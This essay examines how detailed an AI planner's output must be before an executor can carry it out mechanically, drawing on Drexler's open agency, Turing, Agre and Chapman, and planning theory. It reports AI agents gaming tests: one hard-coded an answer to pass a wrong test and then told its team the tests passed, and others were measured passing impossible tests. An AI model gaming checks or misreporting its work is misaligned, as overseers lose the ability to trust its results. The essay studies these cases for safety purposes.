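# How detailed an AI-generated plan must be before carrying it out needs no judgment

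## Why it matters who fills in the details of a plan

An AI system can write a plan for a program, a robot, another AI system, a person or an organisation to carry out. The less detailed the plan is, the more the executor must work out for itself. A step such as "secure funding" leaves almost everything to the executor, while a list of machine commands leaves very little. This matters for AI safety because one proposal for using very capable AI is to let it write plans but not act on them. That separation is less useful if the plans are so sketchy that a second capable system has to decide what they mean and how to carry them out.

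A small repair job in programming shows the range. Suppose a program lists the days of a conference but leaves out the last one. Programmers check software with tests, short routines that run a piece of the program and compare the result with the expected one, and here a test named `test_last_day` fails. Someone could hand over the repair in any of these forms:

- (A) Fix the failing tests.
- (B) Find the function that makes `test_last_day` fail and correct it without changing the tests.
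- (C) In the file `dates.py`, make the upper bound of the range inclusive, then run the tests.
- (D) On line 42 of `dates.py`, replace the string `range(first, last)` with `range(first, last + 1)`. Run the command `pytest`. If it returns an error, stop and report it.

Whoever receives A must first decide what the instruction is for. Repairing the program makes the failure go away, and so does deleting the test. Changing a test is sometimes right, since tests go out of date. Coding agents (AI systems that edit and run software on their own) often do it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,259 fixes that such agents wrote to speed up software, found that 37% changed at least one test file. Most of those fixes added new test cases, more than four in ten altered existing ones, and three removed some. Speeding up a program is a different job from clearing a failing test, but the figures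 show that editing tests is ordinary, and A does not rule it out.

B excludes it, and also names the test. The executor still has to find the fault and decide what the function should do. It could also follow B as written by making the function return the right answer only for the one input that the test checks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a case of this kind. The agent, Kimi K3, had a test file with one wrong test, and its team could not change the file. It wrote a working solution, added one line in front of it to produce the answer that the wrong test required, and told the team that the tests passed.

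In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents violate a written specification to pass tests. They altered the tests to contradict the specification, so every pass was a violation. On the simpler tasks, every prompt they compared forbade changing the tests. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 92% of one set of impossible tasks under a loose wording, compared with 1% under the strictest wording, which told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. But OpenAI's o3 still passed a third of the same tasks under the strict wording, and on larger repairs spread over several files, a stricter prompt only reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 66% to 54%. The strict wording also didn't specify which lines to edit. It ruled out some unwanted ways of complying and allowed the agent to stop, so the experiment is evidence about how much the unstated parts of an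 instruction matter, and only indirectly about detail.

C settles the diagnosis but leaves the executor to decide how to write the change, which bound to alter if the file has several, whether other parts of the program relied on the old behaviour, and what to do if the tests still fail. D removes all of those decisions. Its executor matches and replaces characters, runs a command and checks for an error, which a script of a few lines could do. But D covers only errors from the test command, so it has no instruction for what to do if a colleague has since added a line at the top of the file and moved the string to line 43. A simple script would halt or do nothing, but a language model might well look for the string, which could be what the author wanted or could lead it to a different line that contains the same text.

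### Terms

The *planner* is the system that produces the plan, and the *executor* is whatever carries it out. A *primitive action* is one that a given executor can perform without further instruction or choice. What counts as primitive depends on the executor. For example, replacing a string on a numbered line is primitive for a script with a replace function, but a robot arm at a keyboard would need instructions for every keystroke.

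An *abstract step* is one that the executor can carry out by more than one sequence of primitive actions. A is very abstract, and C is still somewhat abstract. A *refinement* is one way of turning an abstract step into more detailed steps or into primitive actions. B is a refinement of A, and so is "delete `test_last_day`", which B rules out. Moving from A to D leaves the executor fewer refinements to choose from.

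*Granularity* is how close a plan's steps are to the executor's primitive actions. The steps of a fine-grained plan are close to them, and those of a coarse plan are far from them. Executors can have different primitive actions, so the same plan can be fine-grained for one and coarse for another. Granularity can also vary within a single plan. In *RunAgent* (2026), a system that runs plans written in ordinary language, a language model can judge whether a program or a language model should carry out each step. Programs carry out the algorithmic steps, and the language model carries out those that require creativity or work with language. Sorting the steps this way requires interpretation, which the executor's side does.

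### Separating the planner from the executor

Much of the safety interest in this division goes back to K. Eric Drexler, who developed it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent that has goals, makes plans and acts on them. His alternative was a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, that together could do anything the single agent could.

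Drexler uses engineering design as an example. One component talks with the client and turns their wishes into an informal description. Another turns that description into technical specifications. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. Deployment comes after the designs are screened and compared with rival designs. No component has the task of steering the world as a whole towards a preferred state, and Drexler concludes that even superhuman systems could safely offer this kind of design and planning.

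The report also separates strategy from tactics. Drexler expects people to hand control to AI systems where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. Strategic choices allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a human excellent options. In such cases, AI may well propose the options and, once a person has chosen one, carry out the fast, detailed actions.

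A planner that never acts can still affect the world through whoever follows its advice, and Drexler grants that this blurs the line between an adviser and an agent. A system built to get results may manipulate its clients into accepting its advice. To prevent this, Drexler proposes optimising advice for the results it would have *if* the client followed it. The expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how probable the action is, so making the client more likely to accept the advice does not increase the value being optimised.

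This works neatly for a plan like D, where everyone knows what counts as following it, but less neatly for a coarse plan. If the executor picks refinement *r* with probability P(*r*), and the outcome then has expected value V(*r*), the value of the plan given that someone follows it is the sum of P(*r*) × V(*r*) over all the refinements. The calculation no longer includes the client's decision to accept, but it now includes the executor's choices. A planner optimised for that sum has to predict how the executor will read each step, and it has some reason to word the step to influence that reading.

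In a later essay, Drexler called this arrangement *open agency*. Generative models produce a range of plans on request, other models criticise and compare them, people use this help to choose one, and task-focused agents carry it out in increments, within limits on time and budget. Drexler sees several safety advantages. The planner receives its goal as a prompt, so it has no goal of its own to defend against correction. People can inspect the plan before anything happens, whereas a single agent may keep its plan hidden. And because separate systems propose, check and act, imperfect methods for keeping AI systems to their users' intentions can do less damage when they fail.

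In a footnote to the essay, Drexler adds two qualifications that give rise to the problem of detail. He says that downstream components must be able to interpret plan descriptions as actions, and that humans may be able to interpret them too, "with caveats". How detailed a plan must be to meet the first condition depends on the component that receives it. A present-day coding agent can interpret "fix the failing tests" as actions, but a text-replacement script cannot. Even a very coarse plan can therefore meet the condition if the component carrying it out is capable enough.

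The other qualification is that a large model of any capability could fill any role in an open agency, including the executor's. An open agency is a structure of roles and relationships, and Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence" to head off the misunderstanding that the components must be weak. But a coarse plan given to a very capable executor satisfies both conditions, and the executor then does much of the deciding after people have read and approved the plan. A manager who approves A has approved a text that covers both repairing the program and deleting the test. Budgets, deadlines and monitoring would still constrain the executor, but inspecting the plan would be less useful because the choices that matter are not yet in it.

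### Planners and executors in current systems

Engineers now routinely build teams like this, often to save money by giving an expensive model one role and a cheap model the other. They differ on how detailed the plan should be. In the web-task experiments in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), the planner was told to keep the plan as concise as possible and leave the fine-grained actions to the executor. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead told the planner to write a plan that required "ZERO judgment calls" from the executor, with the exact tool and arguments for every step and a branch for each possible outcome.

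But their instructions to the executor called for judgment. If a tool call failed, the executor was to try another tool or another argument, and if the plan lacked a value, it was to derive one from earlier results or search for it, without stopping to ask. Missing values were to be expected, because the planner worked from the task and a list of tools and was told not to carry out any of the task itself. A planner that has not opened `dates.py` cannot write D. At best, it can write a step for finding the right line, followed by steps that depend on what the executor finds.

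Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plan a set of real software repairs and found that success rates ranged from 11.8% with the weakest executor to 76.2% with the strongest. If the plans had required no judgment, the range would probably have been much narrower. It is unclear from these figures how much of the range comes from judgment, since a weak model may also fail at the mechanics of calling tools and keeping track of long outputs.

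The size of the effect also depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues replaced a small executor with a larger model of the same family. The gain was only 2 to 4 percentage points on questions about patient records, where success depends mostly on choosing one correct database call, but 31 to 37 points on questions about company finances, where the executor has to search through long documents.

Other systems give the executor less freedom. The one in *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) comes close to D because its executor follows the planned actions and arguments in order and stops on failure. But the executor is a general-purpose language model, and at every step it receives the goal and its current observation along with the plan. A script would not need the goal, but an executor that can reason about it could depart from the plan, whether or not the plan requires judgment.

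Agents sometimes depart from their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) treats choosing a suitable plan and executing it faithfully as separate capabilities, and notes that agents can fail at either. Fitting the executor to the form of the plan raised success from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on software repairs. A designer who wants execution without judgment therefore needs both a detailed plan and an executor that follows it.

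### The question

Can a plan be detailed enough for an executor to carry it out without intelligent, goal-directed interpretation, and what does it take to reach that level of detail? Interpretation is goal-directed when the executor chooses among ways of filling in the details by how well it expects them to serve an aim. The question is about what the plan requires. A capable executor may still use judgment where the plan doesn't require it, but that is a separate problem with separate remedies.

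For the conference program, D suggests that a plan can be detailed enough to carry out without judgment, at least when it changes one line of one file on a day when nobody else has edited that file. But before D could be written, somebody had to read the code, find the fault, choose the repair and decide what should happen if it failed. Mistakes can also do far more harm than breaking a test when the executor controls live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) documents that agents given vague instructions in such systems act on the wrong target or go further than the task required. The plans that Drexler's open agencies are meant for, such as building a factory or developing a drug, run for years through circumstances that no planner has seen, and it is much less clear that anyone could write a plan as detailed as D for those.

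## Plans that can be followed mechanically and plans that must be interpreted

A person could carry out plan D for the conference program without knowing what the program was for. Mathematicians in the 1920s and 1930s worked out what it means for a method to be mechanical in this way while looking for a method to decide, by calculation alone, whether any given formula of a logical system is provable. Heinrich Behmann, a logician at Göttingen, said in 1921 that this would replace thinking with mechanical calculation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997).

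### Effective procedures

Logicians call a method of this kind an *effective procedure*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for one:

- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each written with a finite number of symbols.
- Anyone who follows it without error gets the desired result in a finite number of steps.
- A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with nothing but paper and pencil.
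- It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

Long multiplication meets all four conditions. A later definition by the philosopher Jack Copeland, given in *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods*, puts the same idea in terms of an obedient clerk who works reliably for as long as the job takes. The condition about insight matters most for plans, but these definitions don't explain what counts as insight.

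In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each offered a formal replacement for the informal idea of an effective procedure. Church proposed that the functions an effective procedure can calculate are exactly the recursive functions, which are built up from a few basic functions by fixed rules. Kurt Gödel was not persuaded until he saw Turing's version, which picks out the same functions but makes it much easier to see why an effective procedure can calculate those and no others.

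Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began with a human calculator, then called a "computer". This person writes on squared paper, uses a finite number of symbols, can see only a limited number of squares at once, and is in one of a finite number of "states of mind". The symbols in view and the state of mind determine what the person does next. Turing divided the work into operations so elementary that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each one, the person changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may enter a new state of mind. A machine can perform each of these operations, so it can do the whole calculation.

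Turing then found a way to leave out the state of mind. Suppose the person does one step at a sitting, writes a note, then goes away and forgets all about it. The note contains just enough to do the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then determine the rest of the calculation, whatever anyone remembers or wants.

The same arrangement gives a rough test for plans. After every step, a new stranger takes over with the plan and a note of how far the work has got, but no idea of its purpose. With D, the strangers would do exactly what a single executor would have done. With A ("fix the failing tests"), one stranger might start repairing the function and the next might delete the test.

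Turing also described *choice machines*, whose instructions sometimes allow more than one move. The machine then waits for an outside operator to choose one. An abstract step in a plan similarly allows more than one action, but the executor must both choose the action and carry it out.

If the planner misdiagnosed the fault, a clerk could follow D exactly and the program would still be broken. D is an effective procedure for replacing a string, running a command and reporting an error, but it is one for repairing the program only if the diagnosis was right. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Turing wrote in a 1945 design for an electronic computer that the machine would solve problems that clerks could solve by fixed rules "without understanding", though whoever wrote the rules would still have needed to understand the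 problem.

### Plans as programs

Philip Agre and David Chapman, two researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, brought this notion into the study of planning. In *What are plans for?* (1988), they used the term *plan-as-program* for the view that using a plan means executing an effective procedure. Almost all the executors built by then worked this way. A plan consisted of primitive actions, such as PUT-ON(A,B), which puts block A on block B, and operators for ordering them. The executor performed the actions and checked any conditions the planner had specified. It never substituted or rearranged anything, and if it got into trouble, it stopped and returned control to the planner. It had no knowledge of the subject beyond what was in the plan.

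Their alternative was *plan-as-communication*, in which using a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language. The user must work out what the plan refers to in the situation at hand, and continually decides afresh what to do. The plan is one aid to those decisions, along with others such as the layout of the equipment or a string tied round a finger. It is good enough if a sensible agent can somehow use it to do what it describes.

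One of Agre and Chapman's four objections to the plan-as-program view was that it turns planning into automatic programming, which is intractable in general. Chapman had proved in 1987 that some operations planners perform on partly specified plans are very hard, and they get harder as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. But a planner can still do well on the cases it meets when the general problem is intractable, and coding agents now write working programs every day. The objection is also about the difficulty of producing such a plan, and a plan that was hard to write may still be easy to follow mechanically.

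An unpredictable world causes more trouble for the executor. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may find the door closed, or may notice a pen on a desk just outside it. A planner can add a branch for the closed door if it thinks of it. The pen on the desk is harder to plan for, because a huge range of things could turn out to be useful and few are easy to notice. In the conference program, a colleague might have added a well-tested function that makes the faulty line unnecessary, but D has no instruction to look for one.

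A plan can also stop making sense while all its stated conditions still hold. Agre and Chapman's example is putting trousers on over shoes, which may be possible but is rarely sensible. Noticing that a plan has stopped making sense takes about as much knowledge as making it did. Agre and Chapman were also dissatisfied with planning systems that returned control to the planner after a failure, which they compared to waiting for a car to hit something before changing direction. How bad this is depends on how much harm a failure does. A script that halts because a string is missing does no harm, so returning control after a failure works well for D.

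They took it as generally agreed that no system could write a complete plan for a realistically complex domain. The executor therefore has to fill in some of the details, and the planner needs information on how much it can leave out. They saw an advantage in leaving details out, since the executor can base its decisions on actual conditions rather than on the planner's prediction of them.

Programmers typically keep plans short, without giving the executor any choices, by building them from ready-made subplans. Each subplan has a contract stating what it will achieve and under what conditions, so the planner can ignore how it works. Agre and Chapman doubted that this would work well outside simple domains, because a subplan has to achieve what its contract states whatever the circumstances. That is hard to ensure for a subplan like "clear the table", but much easier for "run the command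 `pytest`", because decades of engineering have gone into making the command behave the same way every time.

Their remaining objection concerns how words in a plan connect to things in the world. To execute PUT-ON(A,B), a robot has to know which block is A. This would be easy if every object had a bar code, but telling apart suitcases at an airport or turnings on a road takes work, and almost any piece of knowledge may help. Turing's human computer largely avoids this problem because he deals only with known kinds of symbols on squares of paper. Even so, Turing pointed out that nobody can recognise "Theorem 157767733443477" at a glance, so the reader has to compare the numbers figure by figure. A clerk can do that by rote, but there is no comparable routine for finding the right suitcase when two look alike.

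Software is close to the world of bar codes, because files have names and lines have numbers. The operating system can find `dates.py` without judging which file the planner meant. This makes D a favourable case. A label can still lead to the wrong thing, as "line 42" does if a colleague's edit has moved the line. D guards against this by giving the string as well as the number, but few objects outside a computer have two labels that a machine can check against each other.

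### Directions to a subway station

Agre and Chapman tested their view on directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions were to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right, after which the station would be on the left. Three people who did not know the area found their way without difficulty. The route was much more complicated than the directions, and the table shows some of what the walkers had to supply themselves and what an executor that followed the directions literally would need instead.

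| Words in the directions | What the walkers worked out | What a literal-minded executor would need |
|---|---|---|
| "the door" | The front door of the building | Which door, and how to reach it from the flat |
| "down to the end of the street" | Keep going in the same direction, whether or not the street slopes | A heading, and a way to detect where the street ends |
| "Essex" | The street ahead, although no sign near the corner gave its name | A position or a landmark |
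| "left up the hill" | The Avenue de Lafayette, the only hill in view from there | The position of the avenue, a short detour to the right round a fence, and an instruction to cross |
| "the first right" | A street, and not the driveway or parking lot before it | A rule for telling streets from other openings |
| "on your left" | The building that looked like a subway station | A description of the entrance, and where to stop |

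The last column is still far from complete. It contains nothing about traffic, the rubbish outside a grocery on the route, or what to do after getting lost. Agre also relied on people to disobey the directions when the street was full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

The walkers managed because each phrase only had to identify one thing to someone standing at a particular spot. "The hill" would be too vague on a map of Boston, but only one hill was visible from that corner. The walkers knew how to get the rest of the information from their surroundings. The missing sign on Essex Street bothered them, but they all carried on correctly.

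This evidence comes from three people on one short walk, with no comparison group that had more or less detailed directions. It supports the modest claim that a coarse plan can be enough for a competent user who shares the planner's background. It does not establish Agre and Chapman's much stronger suggestion that every plan for acting in the real world depends on innumerable shared understandings and that nobody could express it without them. A robot with a surveyed map and accurate positioning could follow a list of coordinates, with no reference to hills or first rights. The surveyors would have done much of the walkers' interpreting in advance, and the robot would still need some way to deal with a parked van, even if it just stopped.

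Agre and Chapman also videotaped people playing cooperative arcade games, where instructions were shorter still. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once. She might wait for a doorway, or first turn right to kill a monster that would otherwise shoot her in the back. If there was no left turn but an obvious right one, she might assume the other player had misspoken and go right. Viewers generally agreed that she had obeyed the instruction. In another game, one player told the others not to go below an imaginary line on the screen. Nobody withdrew the instruction, but everyone eventually went below the line because they all understood that it was time to attack the monsters there.

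This flexibility lets people who understand each other use brief instructions. It would be both useful and risky in an AI executor, because an agent that treats "don't change the tests" as the players treated the line has to decide for itself when the prohibition no longer applies.

### Why plans made in advance are vague

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had reached similar conclusions, and Agre and Chapman drew on her work. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Suchman studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system, which was designed on the assumption that people's actions reflect an underlying plan. She found that the designers relied on the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances, and that this insensitivity was also a fundamental limitation.

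Suchman opens with an older comparison between two ways of navigating. A European navigator plots a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he must change the plan before responding. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to the objective at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman holds that all action, including planned action, is essentially like the Trukese navigator's.

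On this account, a plan made in advance is necessarily vague because it has to accommodate circumstances nobody can foresee. When people use a plan afterwards to explain what they did, they leave out the improvising, so the action looks as if it simply followed the plan. Anyone checking an AI agent's work therefore has reason not to rely on the agent's statement that it followed the plan, since the statement may omit choices the agent made along the way.

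The word "necessarily" is too strong for plans in general, though it fits a plan that must keep working whatever happens, such as a plan for a voyage. D can be exact because it is allowed to stop and leave surprises to someone else. A planner can therefore avoid vagueness by accepting more interruptions, or by adding branches for the surprises it can foresee. Neither option helps much in the middle of an ocean, or in any job where stopping is dangerous.

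### Whether any instruction can do without interpretation

Two philosophical arguments seem to imply that even long multiplication needs judgment. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult rules well or badly, because they have to pick one that suits the occasion and apply it sensibly. If doing this intelligently meant consulting another rule first, the same would be true of that rule, and nobody would ever act.

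The regress shows that a planner cannot supply everything in writing. It can add instructions for applying the instructions, but at some point the executor must be able to do something without further instruction. Ryle was writing about intelligent performance, but the final ability need not be intelligent, since a habit or a set of gears would also end the regress.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who learns to write out a series by adding two. The pupil is correct up to 1000 but then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that the series *does* continue in the same way. All the earlier exercises fit both the teacher's rule and the pupil's, and any further explanation is only more words, which the pupil could also interpret in an unexpected way. It then seems that a rule can't determine any action, because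 any action agrees with it under some interpretation.

D can be misread in the same way, and one possible misreading is ordinary. Some programming tools count lines from zero, so their "line 42" is the line that most editors show as 43. The planner could add "counting from one", but a sufficiently odd executor could misread that too. Wittgenstein thought the puzzle showed that there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that people show this grasp in what they do when they follow the rule or break it. For example, someone who has learnt to count does not choose a meaning for "add two" before each number.

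A machine avoids the problem more simply, because an instruction can cause it to act without the machine having to work out what the instruction means. Turing (1950) came close to making this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* when he described digital computers. He first explained them as machines that do what a human computer does, but warned that this might be circular as a definition, so he then described their parts. A store holds the instructions and data, an executive unit carries out individual operations, and a control makes sure that the instructions take effect correctly and in the right order. He wrote that "the control is so constructed that this necessarily happens". In his example, the code 6809430217 makes the machine add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and store the result in 4302. The final 17 selects that operation, with no step in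 which the machine chooses between possible meanings of 17.

I find no trace of a regress here, because the last thing in the chain is a mechanism and not another instruction.

An instruction is exact only in relation to whatever carries it out. Exact instructions are usually defined as those that some computer can follow, but *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) points out that this definition means little without an account of what a computer is. For example, if a tool counts lines from zero, a planner writing instructions for it has to know that.

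Knowing what caused the machine's output also isn't enough to judge whether the output is right. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, pointed out that real machines break down. A worn gear causes an adding machine to print a wrong sum, just as a good gear causes it to print the right one. Somebody has to know what the designer intended in order to call the wrong sum a malfunction. Similarly, someone other than a plan's executor must be able to say what each instruction should have produced, and check that it did.

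A plan's symbols must also be connected to the things they stand for. The philosopher Carol Cleland (2002) argued that Turing machines provide at best the outline of a procedure, and that it takes a causal process or an interpretation to make the procedure effective. In a computer, circuits connect the code 17 to addition. A robot that receives PUT-ON(A,B) needs cameras and software to connect "A" to a block, and if the software picks the wrong block, the instruction causes the wrong action just as reliably.

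The reply has another weakness when the executor is a language model. Programs run language models on ordinary chips, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts ChatGPT among the systems that implement effective methods. If being caused to act ruled out interpretation, a coding agent told to "fix the failing tests" would not be interpreting that instruction either. But it has to decide whether to repair the function or delete the test.

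Pengi, a much simpler program, raises the same issue. Agre and Chapman built it to play a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. Its central system consisted entirely of the simplest kind of logic circuits, and it followed no plan. It still picked moves to suit the situation, dropped a line of attack when something got in the way, and took up a new one when an opening appeared. Each operation was mechanical, and the flexibility came from what its designers had built into the circuits.

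The script running D and the agent given A therefore differ in where the missing steps come from. The script's own rules have nothing to do with conferences or tests, and it could edit a recipe just as well. The agent draws on what it learnt in training about code, tests and what programmers usually want. Agre and Chapman describe a dumb executive, which applies no knowledge of the subject except what the plan contains. This gives a workable boundary, in that a plan needs no intelligent interpretation if such an executive could carry it out. A is not an effective procedure by itself, though A and the agent together may amount to one.

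## What an abstract step leaves open

Researchers in automated planning, the field that builds programs to work out courses of action, have a precise way to describe the choices that a plan such as A ("fix the failing tests") leaves to its executor. They need one because no planner can reason about every small movement. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or striking a key. A planner has to work with bigger units, such as giving a conference talk, and leave details that must be settled before anyone can act.

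### Refinements and outcomes

Lascarides (2020), in *Planning and Acting in the Real World II*, uses a trip from home to San Francisco airport as an example. The step "go to the airport" can be refined in two ways: driving to the long-term car park and taking a shuttle, which requires a car at home, or taking a taxi, which requires cash and uses it up. "Drive to the car park" is still an abstract step, because there are several routes. To see everything a step could lead to, a planner has to follow its refinements down to primitive actions.

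Let *R* be the set of these complete refinements that are possible from the starting situation. Each refinement *r* has a set of possible outcomes *O*(*r*), with one member if the world is predictable and several if, say, traffic can affect the result. The possible outcomes of all the refinements in *R* make up the step's *reachable set*. For a two-step plan, the planner takes each situation the first step could lead to, works out what the second step could lead to from there, and pools the results.

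Most of these sets can't be written out as lists. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) instead defines a robot's abstract steps by constraints. One step might contain all of the infinitely many paths that stay inside one region of the floor and end in the next. Refining the step means replacing this set with a smaller one inside it.

Let *V*(*r*) again be the expected value of refinement *r*, judged by the planner's purpose. The plan leaves the executor discretion if *V*(*r*) differs between the refinements in *R*, and the gap between the highest and lowest values is the most that the executor's choice can matter. If the traveller only has to reach the airport, driving and taking a taxi are equally good, so the step leaves no discretion. But if the next step is to pay cash for lunch, taking the taxi spoils the plan, so the step now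 leaves discretion even though its wording and its two refinements are the same.

### Plans that can work and plans that must work

In 2007, Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed a rule for when a planner can accept a plan made of abstract steps without first working out the details. The plan counts as a solution if at least one of its refinements reaches the goal, even if others fail. Under this rule, "go to the airport, then pay cash for lunch" is a solution for a traveller with a car, because driving leaves the cash unspent. The justification is that the planning agent will later choose the refinement itself, in its own interest.

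They called this an *angelic* semantics, a term from the theory of programming. Ribeiro and Cavalcanti (2018), in *Angelic Processes for CSP via the UTP*, explain that an angelic choice always picks an option that leads to success if there is one. With a *demonic* choice, the user cannot control which option is picked and must accept any of them, including one that leads to failure. Demonic choice suits a contract between a user and a software developer, in which the developer may settle whatever the specification leaves open however they like.

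The two kinds of choice correspond to two guarantees that a planner could give about a plan, where *G* is the set of outcomes that meet the goal:

- *Some refinement*: *R* contains at least one refinement *r* for which every outcome in *O*(*r*) is in *G*.
- *Every refinement*: *R* is not empty, and for every refinement *r* in it, every outcome in *O*(*r*) is in *G*.

*R* must not be empty, because a statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Without this requirement, a plan that nobody could carry out would pass the stricter test.

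Both guarantees require every possible outcome of a refinement to meet the goal, so neither depends on luck. They differ only in how they treat the executor's choice of refinement. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) also separates chance from the executor's choice, in a setting where the environment can respond to an action in several ways. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with a successful strategy at the abstract level also has a strategy for carrying out some refinement of it at the detailed level. The guarantee doesn't cover an executor that picks a different refinement.

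A planner can test for the some-refinement guarantee without computing the exact reachable set, which is often too hard. Lascarides describes two approximations. The optimistic one includes every reachable outcome and perhaps some impossible ones, such as having spent the cash *and* left the car at the airport. The pessimistic one includes only outcomes the step can definitely reach. If the pessimistic set contains a goal outcome, the planner can commit to the plan. If the optimistic set contains none, it can discard the plan. Otherwise, it has to refine the plan further. "Pessimistic" describes what the planner knows about the reachable set, and doesn't mean that the planner has allowed for a bad choice by the executor.

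#### Executors with other aims, or none

The some-refinement guarantee is sound when one agent both plans and acts, but it can fail when the planner hands the plan to something else. A booking agent that earns commission from a taxi firm would choose the taxi, and the traveller would go without lunch. An executor with no aims may also choose the taxi. Braun's *Refinement* describes the main loop of one such executor, the Refinement Acting Engine. When a task arrives, the engine collects the methods in its library that apply to the current situation and picks one arbitrarily. Other researchers have connected the engine to a planner that recommends methods by their expected value, but without those recommendations, nothing in the engine favours driving.

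Cost estimates have the same weakness. Vega-Brown and Roy assign an abstract step the cost of the lowest-cost detailed plan it contains. That is the right figure for a robot that will then search for that plan, but an executor that doesn't search for it could incur a much higher cost while following the same abstract plan.

Even an executor with the right aim may be unable to make angelic choices. A computer program can imitate them by backtracking, trying an option and undoing it if it fails. But when Ribeiro and Cavalcanti extended angelic choice to processes that interact with their surroundings, they found that it could avoid every failure only if they dropped the requirement that past events stay fixed. A coding agent can often undo an edit, but a traveller who has paid for a taxi can't recover the fare by deciding to drive, so the executor has to foresee which refinements will fail.

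#### Plans whose executor needs no goal

The every-refinement guarantee makes all of this unnecessary. The plan will work even if the executor chooses arbitrarily or maliciously, provided it stays within the plan and performs each primitive action correctly. The plan can still be quite abstract. As Lascarides points out, you can know that driving to the car park and taking the shuttle will work without knowing the route to the car park.

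This is true of an executor that has a list of routes, or a routine that produces them. An executor that has only the words "drive to the car park" must first find a route, probably by looking for turnings that lead towards the car park, which is already a search for a way to reach a goal. Vega-Brown and Roy note that when a constraint defines a step, it can be difficult even to decide whether any detailed plan satisfies the constraint. So a plan needs no goal-directed executor if every refinement works *and* the executor can produce one without searching.

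Both guarantees also depend on how the goal is written. If the goal in A is that the test run reports no failures, deleting the test reaches it. An executor can therefore be perfectly angelic about the written goal and still defeat its purpose. *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* describes a similar problem in a method where the programmer leaves gaps in a program and the computer searches for values that make it succeed. Many of the successful runs finish in a way that suits the particular input but doesn't correspond to any simple general algorithm. Programmers can exclude these runs by adding conditions that the values must meet.

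A plan with one refinement that reaches the goal and another that wipes a customer database is still a solution under Marthi, Russell and Wolfe's rule. To rule out the damage, the planner has to show that no refinement leads to it. That can be easier than showing that every refinement succeeds, because a refinement that achieves nothing also does no damage. *Inductive Reachability Witnesses* (2020) contrasts targets that some run of a program reaches with targets that every run reaches, and notes that "angelic" and "demonic" can swap meanings when the target is undesirable.

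### When no refinement works

An abstract plan may look sensible but have no workable refinement. In a small example from Vega-Brown and Roy, a robot's plan is to move from region 1 of a floor to region 2, and then from region 3 to region 4. Each step is possible by itself, but the first cannot end anywhere that the second can start, so no path can follow the plan.

Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang studied the *downward refinement property*, which rules this out. A hierarchy of descriptions has this property if every abstract solution can be refined into a detailed one without changing the abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang regarded it as a strong requirement that planning problems often don't meet in practice.

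Abstract descriptions leave out facts that turn out to matter. In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto consider a robot that has to empty a dishwasher. The planner's model records where each dish is, but not its exact shape or the angle at which it lies. Under this model, the best plan may require the robot to pick up a plate when a spatula blocks every possible movement of the arm, and the plan would fail even with perfect cameras and motors. If the model includes the possibility of failure, then for every arm movement the planner has to allow for broken dishes scattered over the kitchen.

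Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, show how to avoid such plans by relating an abstract description to a detailed one. They map each abstract action to a small program of detailed actions, which may leave choices open. If the abstract description is *sound* and implies that a plan is possible and achieves some condition, the detailed description implies the same of at least one refinement of that plan.

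In one example, a company has to deliver a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The abstract description does not specify whether the shipment has priority, and priority shipments may not use route B. A planner that relies only on what the description implies therefore chooses routes A and C, which are open to shipments with or without priority. The detailed description adds that the shipment is express, which gives it priority, and that one road is closed. The plan still works, and the executor only has to choose open roads along the routes.

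Someone has to write both descriptions and check that they correspond. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe's approach also guarantees the property by defining a solution in terms of what the refinements can reach, but it too depends on correct descriptions of what each abstract step can do. A plan in ordinary English usually has neither kind of description. The step "secure funding", for example, doesn't imply that any lender or investor will agree. If none did, a simple executor would stop when it ran out of options, but a more capable one might decide that a smaller project would do, even though nobody who approved the plan would have approved that.

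### Counting the choices

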